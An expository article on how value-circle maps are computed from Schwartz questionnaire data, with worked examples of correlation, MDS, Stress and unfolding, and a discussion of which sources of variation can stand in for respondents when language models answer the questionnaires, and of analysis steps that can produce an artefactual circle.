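# What counts as a respondent when mapping the values of language models

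## How a map of values is computed from questionnaire answers

In psychology, values are broad goals that people treat as guiding principles in their lives, such as safety, independence, pleasure and the welfare of others. Psychologists study them mostly with questionnaires that ask many people how much each goal matters to them. From the answers, they work out how important each value is on average and which values tend to go together. They often show these relationships on a map, a flat diagram that places compatible values close together and conflicting values far apart. In recent years, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have drawn maps from those answers too. But a map depends on differences among the respondents, and a single language model gives nearly the same answers each time, so researchers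 have to introduce variation from some other source. Both the need for variation and the importance of its source follow from the arithmetic of the mapping procedure, which psychologists developed for samples of people.

### Schwartz's theory and its questionnaire

Much of the research on values uses the theory of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn up lists. Milton Rokeach's list of 36 values was very influential, but Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018) point out in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* that it came with no method for predicting how different values connect with attitudes and behaviour. In 1992 Schwartz proposed ten values and arranged them in a circle according to how they relate. Neighbouring values serve compatible motives, so one act can often serve both. For example, a person who looks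 for novelty (stimulation) may also find pleasure (hedonism). Values on opposite sides conflict, as stimulation does with security. This arrangement is called the value circle, and the maps are used mainly to test it.

Schwartz likened the circle to the colour circle, where each hue shades into the next and people name as many colours as is convenient. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) applies this idea by dividing the same circle into 19 narrower values. One practical reason was that self-direction had combined independence of thought with independence of action, but a reanalysis of older data showed that only independence of thought accounted for the known link between self-direction and the personality trait of openness. The table goes round the circle from one broad region to the next, so the last row borders on the first.

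| Region of the circle | The ten values | The nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | benevolence (dependability; caring), universalism (tolerance; concern; nature) |
| Border | – | humility |
| Conservation | conformity, tradition, security | conformity (interpersonal; rules), tradition, security (societal; personal) |
| Border | – | face (protecting one's public image) |
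| Self-enhancement | power, achievement | power (resources; dominance), achievement |
| Border | hedonism | hedonism |
| Openness to change | stimulation, self-direction | stimulation, self-direction (action; thought) |

The theory fixes only the order of the values. It makes no claim about the spacing between them.

The current instrument for the 19 values is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR. It has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes a person in one sentence, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of the items for self-direction in thought: "It is important to him/her to form his/her views independently." The word "value" never appears in the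 items. Because most people regard most values as desirable, four of the six answers express degrees of similarity and only two express dissimilarity.

*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) is the largest published test of the PVQ-RR, with answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled the groups with equal weight and drew one map, on which the 19 values appeared in exactly the predicted order.

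### From ratings to distances

The procedure starts with a table that has one row per respondent and one column per value. Each cell contains the mean of that respondent's ratings on the items for that value. In a human survey, each row represents a person. An example with four invented people and three values is enough to show the steps.

| | Benevolence | Universalism | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
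| Person A | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Person B | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Person C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Person D | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Researchers usually centre the ratings first, by subtracting each respondent's mean rating from each of that respondent's ratings. Person A has a mean of 4, so 6, 5 and 1 become 2, 1 and −3. Centring removes the difference between people who rate everything highly and people who give high ratings sparingly. Levontin and Bardi (2019), in *Using Personal Values to Understand the Motivational Basis of Amity Goal Orientation*, add a reason from the theory itself, which is that values compete. An employee who gets an unreasonable order from the boss can comply, out of conformity and security, or refuse, out of self-direction, and what matters is how important each value is relative to the others. Centred ratings express this relative importance. However, centring also pushes correlations downward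 as an arithmetic side effect.

The next step is to correlate each pair of columns across the rows. For two values x and y the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the column means and the sums run over respondents. It ranges from −1 to 1. In the example, benevolence and universalism both have a mean of 4. The four people deviate from it by 2, 1, −1 and −2 on benevolence and by 1, 2, −2 and −1 on universalism. The products of these deviations add up to 8, the squared deviations add up to 10 for each value, and r is 8/10, or 0.80. The same sum gives about −1.00 for benevolence and power (−0.997 before rounding) and −0.84 for universalism and power. People in this small sample who care about those close to them also tend to care about humanity at large, and they care little for power.

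These figures use the raw ratings to keep the arithmetic short. Centring the ratings first would change the figures to roughly 0.70, −0.93 and −0.91. With only three values, each rating strongly affects a person's mean, much more than it would with 57 items.

Making the map requires converting correlations into distances, so that a higher correlation gives a shorter distance. One common conversion is d = √(2 − 2r). If each column is shifted to a mean of zero and scaled to length one, d is the straight-line distance between the two columns. A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, no correlation gives 1.41, and a correlation of −1 gives 2, the largest possible value. Benevolence and universalism are 0.63 apart, benevolence and power 2.00, and universalism and power 1.92. For the 19 values of the PVQ-RR, the same step produces 171 distances, one for each pair.

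### From distances to a map

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is a family of methods for placing one point for each value so that the distances between points match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. The example can be worked out by hand. If benevolence is at the origin and power is 2.00 units to its right, universalism must be 0.63 units from benevolence and 1.92 from power. That places universalism 0.18 units to the right of benevolence and 0.61 above or below it, since the mirror image fits equally well. On the resulting map, benevolence and universalism are close together, and power is far from both.

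Three points with distances like these always fit on a plane, but more points generally do not. For example, four equally dissimilar values would have to sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. The best flat map of them is a square, whose diagonals are too long and whose sides are too short. Stress measures this misfit. The most common version, Stress-1, is the sum of the squared differences between the map distances and the target distances derived from the data, divided by the sum of the squared map distances, with the square root taken of the result. A perfect fit gives 0. The square gives about 0.17 if the target distances are the dissimilarities themselves.

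The analyst chooses how strictly the distances on the map must match the dissimilarities. Metric MDS preserves the sizes of the dissimilarities, at least up to a linear rule. *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values* used this form. Ordinal MDS preserves only their rank order, so the most dissimilar pair should lie farthest apart, the next most dissimilar pair second farthest, and so on. It is less strict than metric MDS and more common in value research. With ordinal MDS, the choice of conversion formula also doesn't matter, since any formula that turns higher correlations into smaller dissimilarities produces the same ranking.

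The program starts with an initial layout of the points, calculates the Stress, moves the points to lower it, and repeats until further moves no longer reduce it. The starting layout can affect the result because the program may stop at a layout that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Many studies use a Torgerson start, a layout calculated algebraically from the dissimilarities. Others start with the values in their theoretical positions, which can bias the result toward the theory.

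A published map is therefore hard to judge without its settings. *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* (Oeschger, Makarova and colleagues, 2024) reports almost all of them. It uses the answers of 1,523 people in Switzerland and 1,149 in the United Kingdom from the tenth round of the European Social Survey, which has representative national samples. The respondents had completed a 21-item version of the questionnaire, which measures the ten original values. The researchers centred each person's ratings on that person's mean and used the R package smacof to run an ordinal MDS in two dimensions, with a start configuration taken from the theory. The map showed the expected circle, with a Stress-1 of 0.056.

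The Swiss and British map's Stress of 0.056 is close to good by the customary benchmarks. *From Affect to Values*, a study that compares text-based scores of values with self-reports, lists these as 0.20 for poor, 0.10 for fair, 0.05 for good and 0.025 for excellent. Levontin and Bardi mapped 12 values together with four attitudes to achievement, such as the wish to outdo others, in three Israeli samples of 146, 352 and 182 people. Their analysis was also ordinal, but it used a Torgerson start, and Stress-1 was between 0.156 and 0.177. They call this a good representation of the data, though by the benchmarks it lies between fair and poor. Part of the difference arises because a map of 16 points has 120 distances to fit, while a map of ten has 45. The figure also depends on which version of Stress a study reports. For their first sample, Levontin and Bardi print four versions for the same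 map, ranging from 0.031 to 0.460.

Low Stress shows that a map fits the correlations, but not that it resembles Schwartz's circle or any other map. To compare two maps, researchers use a Procrustes comparison, which superimposes them as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. Rotating, flipping or sliding a map doesn't change the distances within it, so the analyst is free to do all three, and usually to enlarge or shrink the map as well. In the pooled map of 49 groups, the self-transcendence values lie at the upper left. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places them at the lower right in its map of 9,590 respondents to the PVQ-RR. This difference in position can't be interpreted until one map has been rotated to fit the other.

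Value researchers commonly express the remaining agreement as Tucker's phi, a coefficient calculated separately for the horizontal and vertical coordinates. It equals 1 when the two sets of coordinates are proportional. By convention, values above 0.90 count as agreement and values below 0.85 as a clear lack of it. Schwartz and Cieciuch fitted the map of each of their 49 groups to the pooled map. All 49 agreed with it on the first dimension and 40 on the second, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85. The pooled map is an average of the same 49 groups, but the result is still informative about the theory because that average was separately found to follow the theoretical order.

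The number of rows also matters. Levontin and Bardi note that samples of just over 100 people have repeatedly been enough to recover the circle. Schwartz and Cieciuch found no effect of sample size on agreement, but their smallest group had 226 members. Wang and colleagues compared age groups with their full sample, and only one group failed on both dimensions, with coefficients of 0.78 and 0.48. It was also by far the smallest, with 91 people aged 51 to 60. They suggest that the cause was either the group's size or its members' formative years, which included the Cultural Revolution. Sample size seems the safer guess, since correlations from so few people are unstable.

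### What a single respondent can supply

A questionnaire gives two separate results, which require different things of the sample. The mean profile shows how important each value is. Across the 49 cultural groups, the median of the centred group means ranged from 0.79 for benevolence (caring) to −1.40 for power (dominance). The correlations, and the map computed from them, show which values rise and fall together across respondents. Neither result can be inferred from the other. For example, universalism (concern) and universalism (nature) lie in the same part of the circle, but their medians were 0.50 and −0.11.

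The invented sample illustrates that a value's mean is independent of its position on the map. If all four people had rated benevolence one point lower, its mean would drop from 4 to 3, but every correlation and distance would stay the same. If the same four power ratings were instead reassigned so that persons A to D rated power 6, 5, 2 and 1, the mean of power would still be 3.5. But its correlation with benevolence would change from about −1.00 to about 1.00, and power would move from the far side of the map to a place beside benevolence.

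A mean profile can be computed from a single respondent. Person A's is 6, 5 and 1, or 2, 1 and −3 after centring, though it may not be typical of anyone else. Computing a correlation requires more than one respondent.

Suppose a language model takes the place of the four people. Researchers give it the questionnaire four times, called runs, and it answers 6, 5 and 1 in every run. The table still has four rows, but the mean of the benevolence column is 6 and every entry deviates from it by 0. The deviations in the other two columns are also 0, so all the standard deviations are zero. The products in the numerator of the formula are zero too, which makes the correlation between any two values 0/0. This is undefined, unlike a correlation of zero, which would mean that the two values vary independently of each other. There is therefore no distance to put on a map, and adding more identical runs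 would not change that.

A little variation between runs doesn't make the correlations much more informative. Suppose 99 of 100 runs rate benevolence 6, universalism 5 and power 1, and the other run rates them 5, 4 and 1. Benevolence and universalism now correlate at exactly 1.00 because of that one run, while every correlation with power remains undefined. The formula divides by the spread of the ratings, however small, so one-point changes in a single run out of a hundred can produce as strong a correlation as a deep division among thousands of people. The finished map would look the same in either case.

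Among people, answers vary because different people hold different values. The map describes how people differ from one another, which is not necessarily how values conflict within one person. For a language model, the researcher has to choose the source of variation. The rows may come from repeated runs, in which case the answers vary because the model's word choice is partly random. They may also come from different wordings of the same questions, from personas (descriptions of people whom the model has to imitate), or from different models. The computation treats all of these alike, so it cannot determine which rows may stand in for people.

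## Differences between people and variation within one person

Value researchers faced the question of what a row of data should contain long before anyone gave their questionnaires to a language model. Schwartz explains the circle of values by conflicts within single decisions, where one act can't serve two opposing values, but the usual map only compares different people. Researchers have since looked for the circle within individuals by questioning people several times a day and by using a method that places each person's profile on a shared map.

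### Value traits and value states

*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes value traits, which are a person's lasting priorities, from value states, which are what matters to the person during a particular act. The PVQ-RR measures value traits. Someone who values benevolence highly is more sensitive to occasions that call for it, but doesn't always behave benevolently.

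This distinction clears up an apparent inconsistency in the theory. A person can value both security and stimulation and act on both, for example by paying into a pension in the morning and going climbing in the afternoon. The two values conflict only when a single act would have to serve both.

Researchers can compare traits either between people or within one person, and they can do the same with states. *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle, 2021) therefore distinguishes four structures. The table states each one as a question.

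| | Between people | Within one person |
|---|---|---|
| Value traits | Do people who generally care more than others about one value also care more about its neighbours? | Does a person give neighbouring values similar importance in general? |
| Value states | Do people who pursue one value more than others do in daily life also pursue its neighbours more? | When one value matters more to a person than usual, do its neighbours matter more too? |

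To compare the four structures, Skimina and her co-authors asked adults to complete the PVQ-RR and to report for a week how important different values were in their everyday actions. The study had three rounds, five to seven weeks apart, with overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 people. All four structures were stable over time and agreed with Schwartz's model to some degree. The researchers argue that the within-person structure of value states captures the circle most accurately, which fits Schwartz's explanation, since the conflict he describes arises within a single act.

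In people, all four structures resemble the circle, so a circle on a map doesn't show which of them produced it. The same is true of a circle from language-model data.

### Why the structures can differ

The rough agreement among the four structures is an empirical finding about human values that the arithmetic doesn't guarantee. Suppose three people each rate, at three times of day, how important achievement and benevolence are to them. Each cell of the table shows the achievement rating first and the benevolence rating second.

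| | Morning | Afternoon | Evening | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person E | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Person F | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Person G | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

Within each person, the correlation between the two values is −1, because achievement rises exactly as benevolence falls. Across the three people's means it is 1, because the people who care more about achievement also care more about benevolence. Correlating all nine pairs together gives 0, because the products of the deviations between people add up to 6 and those within people to −6. On a map, the distance between achievement and benevolence would be 0 using the means, 2 using one person's ratings, and 1.41 using all nine pairs. Centring the ratings wouldn't necessarily remove the discrepancy, since person G might rate both values highly at the expense of others, such as tradition.

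Peter Molenaar, a psychologist who works on statistical methods, made the general argument in 2004 using the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if statistics computed across many people at one time match those computed across many occasions for one person. This requires everyone to follow the same statistical model, with means, variances and correlations that stay constant over time. Persons E, F and G have different averages, so they don't follow the same model. Real people also differ in their average priorities, so researchers have to measure each person repeatedly to learn how values vary within individuals.

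Correlations across people can also hide what motivates each person. Skimina and colleagues describe earlier work by Lönnqvist and colleagues on "value-ambivalent" behaviour. Values on one side of the circle motivate this behaviour in some people, while values on the other side motivate it in others. Across the whole sample the two associations cancel out, so the behaviour appears unrelated to values.

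### Values during everyday acts

The first direct test of Schwartz's explanation used experience sampling, in which people report on their daily lives several times a day. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, collected reports on 13,873 acts from 374 participants in Poland. For seven days, a phone app prompted each participant seven times a day at random moments between 9.30 am and 9.30 pm. Participants wrote down what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and said whether they had chosen the activity or other people or circumstances had imposed it. They then rated how important each of nine values had been in that activity, on a scale from 1 to 4. Hedonism was worded as "enjoy yourself" and security as "avoid danger". The researchers left out tradition because they assumed that people seldom pursue it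 in everyday behaviour.

On average, participants answered 37 of the 49 prompts. They described 9,592 acts as chosen and 4,254 as imposed. The value states reproduced the circle for chosen acts but not for imposed ones. The researchers had predicted this difference, which makes the result more convincing than a circle alone would be. The difference also makes sense, because when someone else decides what a person does, the values that matter during the act need not reflect a compromise among that person's own goals.

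However, the values that mattered most during everyday acts differed substantially from those the same people rated highest in general, and the researchers suggest that value states depend more on the situation than on a person's general priorities. So the circle can appear in both kinds of data even when the mean profiles differ. The evidence is limited because the participants had a mean age of 24, 79% of them were women, and a single question measured each value. A table of acts contains many rows from each person, so its correlations can mix differences between people with changes within them, as in the nine-pair example. The 2021 comparison therefore treats the two structures of value states separately.

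### Placing people and values on one map

One person's row of ratings can't produce a correlation, but unfolding, another scaling method, can use the pattern within it. Unfolding places people and values as points in the same space, so that each person lies close to the values they rate highly and far from those they rate low.

For persons A to D in the earlier example, the analyst first subtracts each rating from 6, the top of the scale. Person A's ratings of 6 for benevolence, 5 for universalism and 1 for power become 0, 1 and 5. These are the target distances from A's point to the three value points. The target distances are 1, 0 and 4 for person B, 3, 4 and 1 for person C, and 4, 3 and 0 for person D.

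The program then looks for positions for all seven points. Suppose it first places benevolence at 0, universalism at 1 and power at 5 on a line. Person A fits perfectly at 0 and person B at 1. Person D almost fits near power, but the line is one unit too long. Person C fits badly because C rates benevolence above universalism, while anyone near power on this line is closer to universalism. At position 4, C is the right distance from power but one unit too far from benevolence and one unit too close to universalism.

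From there, the program moves the people and the values until it can't reduce the total misfit any further. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, give this total as

L = Σₚ Σᵥ (δₚᵥ − b·dₚᵥ)²,

where δₚᵥ is the target distance between person p and value v, dₚᵥ is their distance on the map, and b is a positive scaling factor that applies to the whole map. The formula contains no distances between values. Two values end up close together only if people tend to be about equally far from both.

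A map of raw ratings needs a third dimension, in which a person's distance from the plane of the values reflects how highly that person rates values overall. Centring the ratings removes the need for this dimension. But centred ratings have no natural maximum, so the analyst has to choose a constant to subtract them from, and too large a constant can produce a circle from any data.

Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017), in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, applied unfolding to centred ratings from five samples:

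| Sample | People | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| British psychology students | 327 | Schwartz Value Survey, 57 items |
| British students of various subjects | 69 | Portrait Values Questionnaire, 40 items |
| Representative sample of British residents | 2,261 | Portrait Values Questionnaire, 21 items |
| Adults in the United States | 151 | Portrait Values Questionnaire, 40 items |
| Students in Iran | 75 | Portrait Values Questionnaire, 40 items, in Farsi |

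In the Schwartz Value Survey, an older instrument, respondents rate how important each named value is as a guiding principle in their lives. In all five samples, the values formed a clear circle, largely in the predicted order, with the people scattered inside it. The map also represented most individuals well. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz conclude that the circle exists within individuals.

"Within individuals" here means that one arrangement of values suits most people's profiles. For example, a person who rates power highest will tend to rate achievement nearly as high and universalism much lower. Each person still supplied only one row of data, and the program estimated the positions of the values from everyone's answers at once. Testing whether a person's concern for universalism falls when their concern for power rises from one day to the next requires repeated measurement.

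The method also needs the other people in the sample. A single profile determines how far each value should be from the person's point but not in which direction, so each value could lie anywhere on a ring around that point and the map would still fit perfectly. Identical runs of a language model would have the same problem, because they would all share one point. The correlations between values would be undefined, as shown earlier, but unfolding would still produce a map, with a Stress of zero and no information about how the values relate to each other.

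Once the value points are in place, however, researchers can calculate how badly each person fits the map. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, did this for 13 samples totalling 7,126 children and adolescents, who reported their values at least twice. A child who rated achievement high and its neighbour power low, for instance, would get a high misfit score. The researchers calculated the scores once with value points estimated from each sample and once with the points fixed in their theoretical positions. They also shuffled each child's ratings among the values 500 times to see how well the method fits profiles without structure. With the estimated points, the real ratings fit better than the shuffled ones in all 13 samples.

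Children whose answers fit the map poorly at first tended to change their values more later. The pooled correlations between misfit and change were 0.29 to 0.40 for maps based on the sample and 0.15 to 0.20 for the theoretical circle. Daniel and colleagues interpret this as evidence that incoherent values precede change. Careless answering may explain part of the correlation, since a child who answers at random will fit poorly and also give different answers the next time.

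Borg and Bardi report that Borg, Dobewall and Aavik showed in 2016 that the unfolding model formally implies the MDS map based on correlations across people, but that the map does not imply the unfolding model. Unfolding leads to the correlational map because, when people's points are spread out inside a circle of values, two neighbouring values are at similar distances from any given person. Each person therefore gives them similar ratings, and the two values correlate highly. A person who is closer to one of two opposing values is further from the other, so ratings of opposing values correlate negatively.

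The reverse doesn't hold because correlations don't preserve individual profiles. If everyone rated universalism three points lower, on a scale long enough to allow it, universalism and benevolence would remain neighbours on the correlational map. But people who had rated the two about equally would now rate them three points apart, so their profiles would fit the circle poorly if the value points stayed fixed. A circular map of correlations can therefore come from a sample in which hardly any individual's ratings follow the circle.

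### Conversations as rows

*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used conversations as the rows of its data. Eighteen people uploaded 79 chat logs, each from exchanges with one contact or group. Software split the logs into conversations wherever more than two hours passed between messages. Google's Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, then rated how strongly the participant expressed each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation, from 1 to 5, or recorded that there was no evidence. This produced 5,869 annotated conversations.

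The further apart two values lay on the circle, the lower their correlation was on average. The researchers first centred the ratings by participant to remove differences between people in their overall rating level. The average correlation was then 0.26 for adjacent values, 0.09, 0.03 and −0.10 at increasing distances, and −0.17 for opposing values. Without centring, the averages ran from 0.28 to −0.19, so differences in overall level explain little of the pattern.

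One participant had uploaded chats from two group projects. He showed more power and less benevolence in the project he led than in the one where he was an ordinary member, and he attributed the difference to what each role required. A questionnaire about his general priorities would have produced a single profile, which would have hidden this difference.

However, the language model that rated the conversations had instructions to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory. It also had definitions of all ten values and rated them together. If it treats tradition and conformity as similar ideas, its ratings of them will rise and fall together whatever people write. These two values did have the highest correlation of any adjacent pair, at 0.61. Only 18% of the conversations had a rating for tradition.

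Participants' own judgements give the ratings some independent support. Before seeing any results, participants judged whether they showed more of a given value towards one contact than towards another. Excluding neutral answers, their judgements matched the direction of the system's estimates 71.2% of the time. But each comparison concerns only one value, so they don't test the correlations between values. Koo and colleagues treat the circular order as a check on the quality of the ratings. That is reasonable if people's conversations do follow the circle, but the same result can't then be independent evidence that they do.

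### Human counterparts of language-model samples

Repeated runs of one language model most resemble within-person value states, because all the rows of data come from the same source. In the human studies, though, people's circumstances change between reports. For example, someone moves from work to dinner with friends, and different values become relevant. Runs with an identical prompt differ only by chance, which is more like asking a person the same question several times within a minute. Rewording the questions adds variation, but it changes the measurement, not the situation.

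A closer equivalent of experience sampling would give a model many different tasks and measure the values it expresses in each. Even then, a system that works on instructions has no obvious counterpart to the difference between chosen and imposed acts, which determined whether the circle appeared in people.

A pool of different models resembles a between-person sample. Each model contributes a profile, and the correlations describe how the models differ. A structure found between people need not hold within one person, so a circular arrangement of values in such data wouldn't show that any one model trades off its values in that pattern.

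Persona data also have a row for each person described, like a between-person sample, but a single model produces all the answers. The correlations therefore show how that model changes its answers from one description to another. They could match those of a human sample if the model has learned how people's values differ, but a match would not show how the model's answers vary when it has no persona to imitate.

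The nine-pair example applies directly to tables that combine several models with several runs of each. Researchers can isolate the differences between models by averaging each model's runs before correlating, or isolate the variation between runs by subtracting each model's own mean for each value. Correlating all the rows mixes the two, and the result changes with the number of runs and with the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choice is.

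A researcher can still apply one of the human tests to a model that gives the same answers every time. The researcher fixes the value points on the theoretical circle, finds the position that best fits the model's profile, and calculates the remaining misfit, as Daniel and colleagues did for each child. A good fit is far from guaranteed, because the position has only two coordinates while the profile has ten ratings.

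## Analysis steps that can produce a circle by themselves

Even a map drawn from many respondents can look circular because of how the data were analysed. Some routine steps favour a round layout, and one can even put the values in the theoretical order. This is easiest to see when the ratings have no structure. Suppose a language model answers a questionnaire on the ten original values 100 times, and its rating of each value varies a little from run to run, independently of the others. The true correlation between any two values is then zero, so the analysis shouldn't produce a circle.

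### Centring

Centring makes each run's ratings add up to zero, so whenever one rating is above zero, the others have to be below it on average. This creates negative correlations between unrelated values. Suppose the ratings of k values are uncorrelated and all have variance σ². Their mean has variance σ²/k, and its covariance with each of them is also σ²/k. Subtracting the mean leaves each value with variance σ² − σ²/k and each pair with covariance −σ²/k, so the correlation between any two values becomes

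r = −(σ²/k) / (σ² − σ²/k) = −1/(k − 1).

Centring uncorrelated values with equal variances produces a correlation between each pair of −0.50 for three values, −0.11 for ten and −0.06 for 19. The result is the same if all the raw correlations are, say, 0.30, because centring removes whatever the values share equally. In centred data on ten values, the neutral point is therefore about −0.11, so a correlation of that size between power and universalism would not be evidence of conflict.

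In the example, centring lowers all 45 correlations by about the same amount, so it doesn't turn any two values into neighbours. It changes human data more, because people differ in how highly they rate values overall. Borg and Bardi examined this in six samples, five of which Borg, Bardi and Schwartz had used for unfolding. The sixth consisted of 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. Between 76% and 100% of the raw correlations among the ten values were positive. The first principal component, the weighted sum of the values that captures the most variation between people, accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance and correlated with people's mean ratings at 0.978 to 0.995. Centring therefore removes almost exactly the largest source of variation in the raw ratings.

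They then ran two ordinal MDS analyses on each set of correlations, one that placed the points freely and one that forced them onto a perfect circle. The table gives Stress-1.

| Sample | Free map, raw | Free map, centred | Perfect circle, raw | Perfect circle, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British psychology students | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.195 | 0.155 |
| British students of various subjects | 0.074 | 0.086 | 0.165 | 0.106 |
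| British residents | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| Adults in the United States | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.076 | 0.059 |
| Students in Iran | 0.096 | 0.139 | 0.229 | 0.153 |
| Adults in 29 European countries | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.101 | 0.045 |

Centring made the maps rounder, but the free maps fit slightly worse after centring in all six samples. The paper's abstract reports that centring also lowered Stress, which is true only of the maps forced onto a perfect circle. For the British psychology students, forcing the points onto a circle raised Stress by 0.117 with raw ratings and by 0.027 with centred ones.

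A likely reason is that some values follow a person's overall rating level more closely than others. In the Iranian sample, the ten values' correlations with the first component ranged from −0.01 to 0.75. A value that hardly follows the overall level correlates weakly with most others in the raw data, so its point tends to sit away from the rest. Centring removes much of this difference.

Whether the rounder map is a distortion or a correction depends on what a respondent's mean rating reflects. The usual defence of centring is that the mean reflects response style, in particular acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content. Acquiescence inflates positive correlations and weakens negative ones, which can hide real structure. Borg and Bardi cite a study by Rammstedt, Goldberg and Borg of personality ratings from people with little formal education, in which the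 expected five factors appeared clearly after a correction for each person's mean but not in the raw ratings. If value ratings contain the same bias, it is the raw map that is distorted.

Borg and Bardi argue that the mean may also carry real information, because some people may be more guided by values in general. In the European sample, the mean rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. Self-direction correlated at 0.23 with a sense of direction before centring and at 0.11 afterwards. But these outcomes are also self-ratings, so a habit of choosing high answers could explain part of the correlations. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre.

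### Equal dissimilarities

After centring, the correlations in the example scatter around −0.11. With 100 runs, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.1, so most of the distances lie between 1.42 and 1.56. With 10,000 runs, the distances are more alike, and most lie between 1.48 and 1.50. *Stochastic non-metric MDS for noisy high-dimensional data* (Damrich and Kobak, 2026) describes the general principle that distances become nearly equal as the number of noisy dimensions grows, and in a value map each respondent supplies one dimension.

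For a map of a given size, the best compromise on a plane is the layout with the largest average distance between points. A clump in the middle would contain many short distances, so the best layout spreads the points around the edge. Damrich and Kobak found that four to seven equidistant points form a regular polygon. With eight or more, a complete ring is too crowded, and moving some points inside it gives a better fit.

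They also derived how badly a regular polygon of n points fits equal distances. Expressed as Stress-1, the result is

Stress-1 = √[1 − 2 cot²(π/2n) / (n(n − 1))].

For four points this gives 0.17, the Stress of the square described earlier. It gives 0.338 for a ring of ten and 0.385 for a ring of 19. Moving one of the ten points to the centre lowers the Stress to 0.331, so the map of ten unrelated values looks like a circle of nine with one value in the middle. A reader who expects Schwartz's circle could easily mistake this map for a good replication with one misplaced value.

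Buja, Logan and colleagues (1994) proved in *Inequalities and Positive-Definite Functions Arising from a Problem in Multidimensional Scaling* that, for large numbers of points, the ideal layout is an evenly filled line in one dimension, a disc that gets denser towards the rim in two, and the surface of a sphere in three. About 13% of the points on the disc lie within half its radius, compared with 25% on an evenly filled disc. The work began when Buja accidentally scrambled a good data set before mapping it in three dimensions, and the points formed a sphere.

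De Leeuw and Stoop (1984), in *Upper Bounds for Kruskal's Stress*, concluded that minimising Stress-1 probably favours regularly shaped layouts. Buja and colleagues report that De Leeuw and Stoop set all dissimilarities to the same value and obtained points spaced evenly on two or more concentric circles. The shape depends on the measure of misfit. Some programs compare squared distances, and Hughes and Lowe (2002), in *Artefactual Structure from Least-Squares Multidimensional Scaling*, showed that this turns structureless data into a ring. This happens because, for a given overall size, the misfit of squared distances is lowest when all points are equally far from the centre.

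Real data usually combine structure with noise. Buja and colleagues expect the noise to bend a map towards these round shapes even when the underlying structure is straight. They suggest that this contributes to the "horseshoe effect", in which MDS maps curve for reasons unrelated to the subject matter. So noise can cause part of the roundness in a map of values even when the data have some real structure.

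In metric MDS, the Stress of 0.33 is a clear sign of poor fit, since it is far above the customary threshold of 0.20. Stress is a weaker warning in ordinal MDS, which fits only the ranking of the distances, because even tiny chance differences produce a ranking. For example, four unrelated values might have six distances that all lie near 1.49. If the two largest distances belong to pairs that share no value, a square reproduces the ranking perfectly, with those pairs on the diagonals and the other four on the sides. This happens in one of five random rankings. The metric Stress would be about 0.17, while the ordinal Stress would be 0.

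The same flexibility also helps ordinal MDS tolerate noise. Damrich and Kobak simulated 99 points in three groups, added up to a million dimensions of noise and tested whether the groups remained recognisable on the map. Ordinal MDS tolerated far more noise than metric MDS. The number of noise dimensions it could handle grew roughly with the fourth power of the distance between the groups, compared with the square for metric MDS. Noise can make all distances large and similar while leaving their ranking mostly intact. Ordinal MDS is therefore a reasonable choice when the structure is weak, but its Stress is a poor measure of how weak the structure is.

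### The starting layout

When all the dissimilarities are equal, the order of the values on the map is arbitrary. Ten values can go round a circle in 181,440 orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and all of them fit equally well because exchanging two values changes none of the dissimilarities. The starting layout determines which order appears in the finished map.

A map on a single line shows why the program doesn't search through the alternatives. De Leeuw explains in *Fitting Distances by Least Squares* that finding the best one-dimensional solution requires going through all possible orders of the points, because the program can get stuck in many of them. To swap two neighbouring points, it would have to move them through the same position, which raises Stress before it can fall again. When the dissimilarities are equal, the program can get stuck in any order. On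 a plane, points have more room to move around each other, but the program can still get stuck.

Now suppose the analyst starts metric MDS with the values evenly spaced on the circle in their theoretical positions. If all the dissimilarities are exactly equal, the layout's symmetry keeps the points from moving around the circle in either direction, so the program adjusts the size of the circle and stops. The published map would show Schwartz's order exactly, although the data contained no information about it, and only the Stress of 0.34 would indicate a problem.

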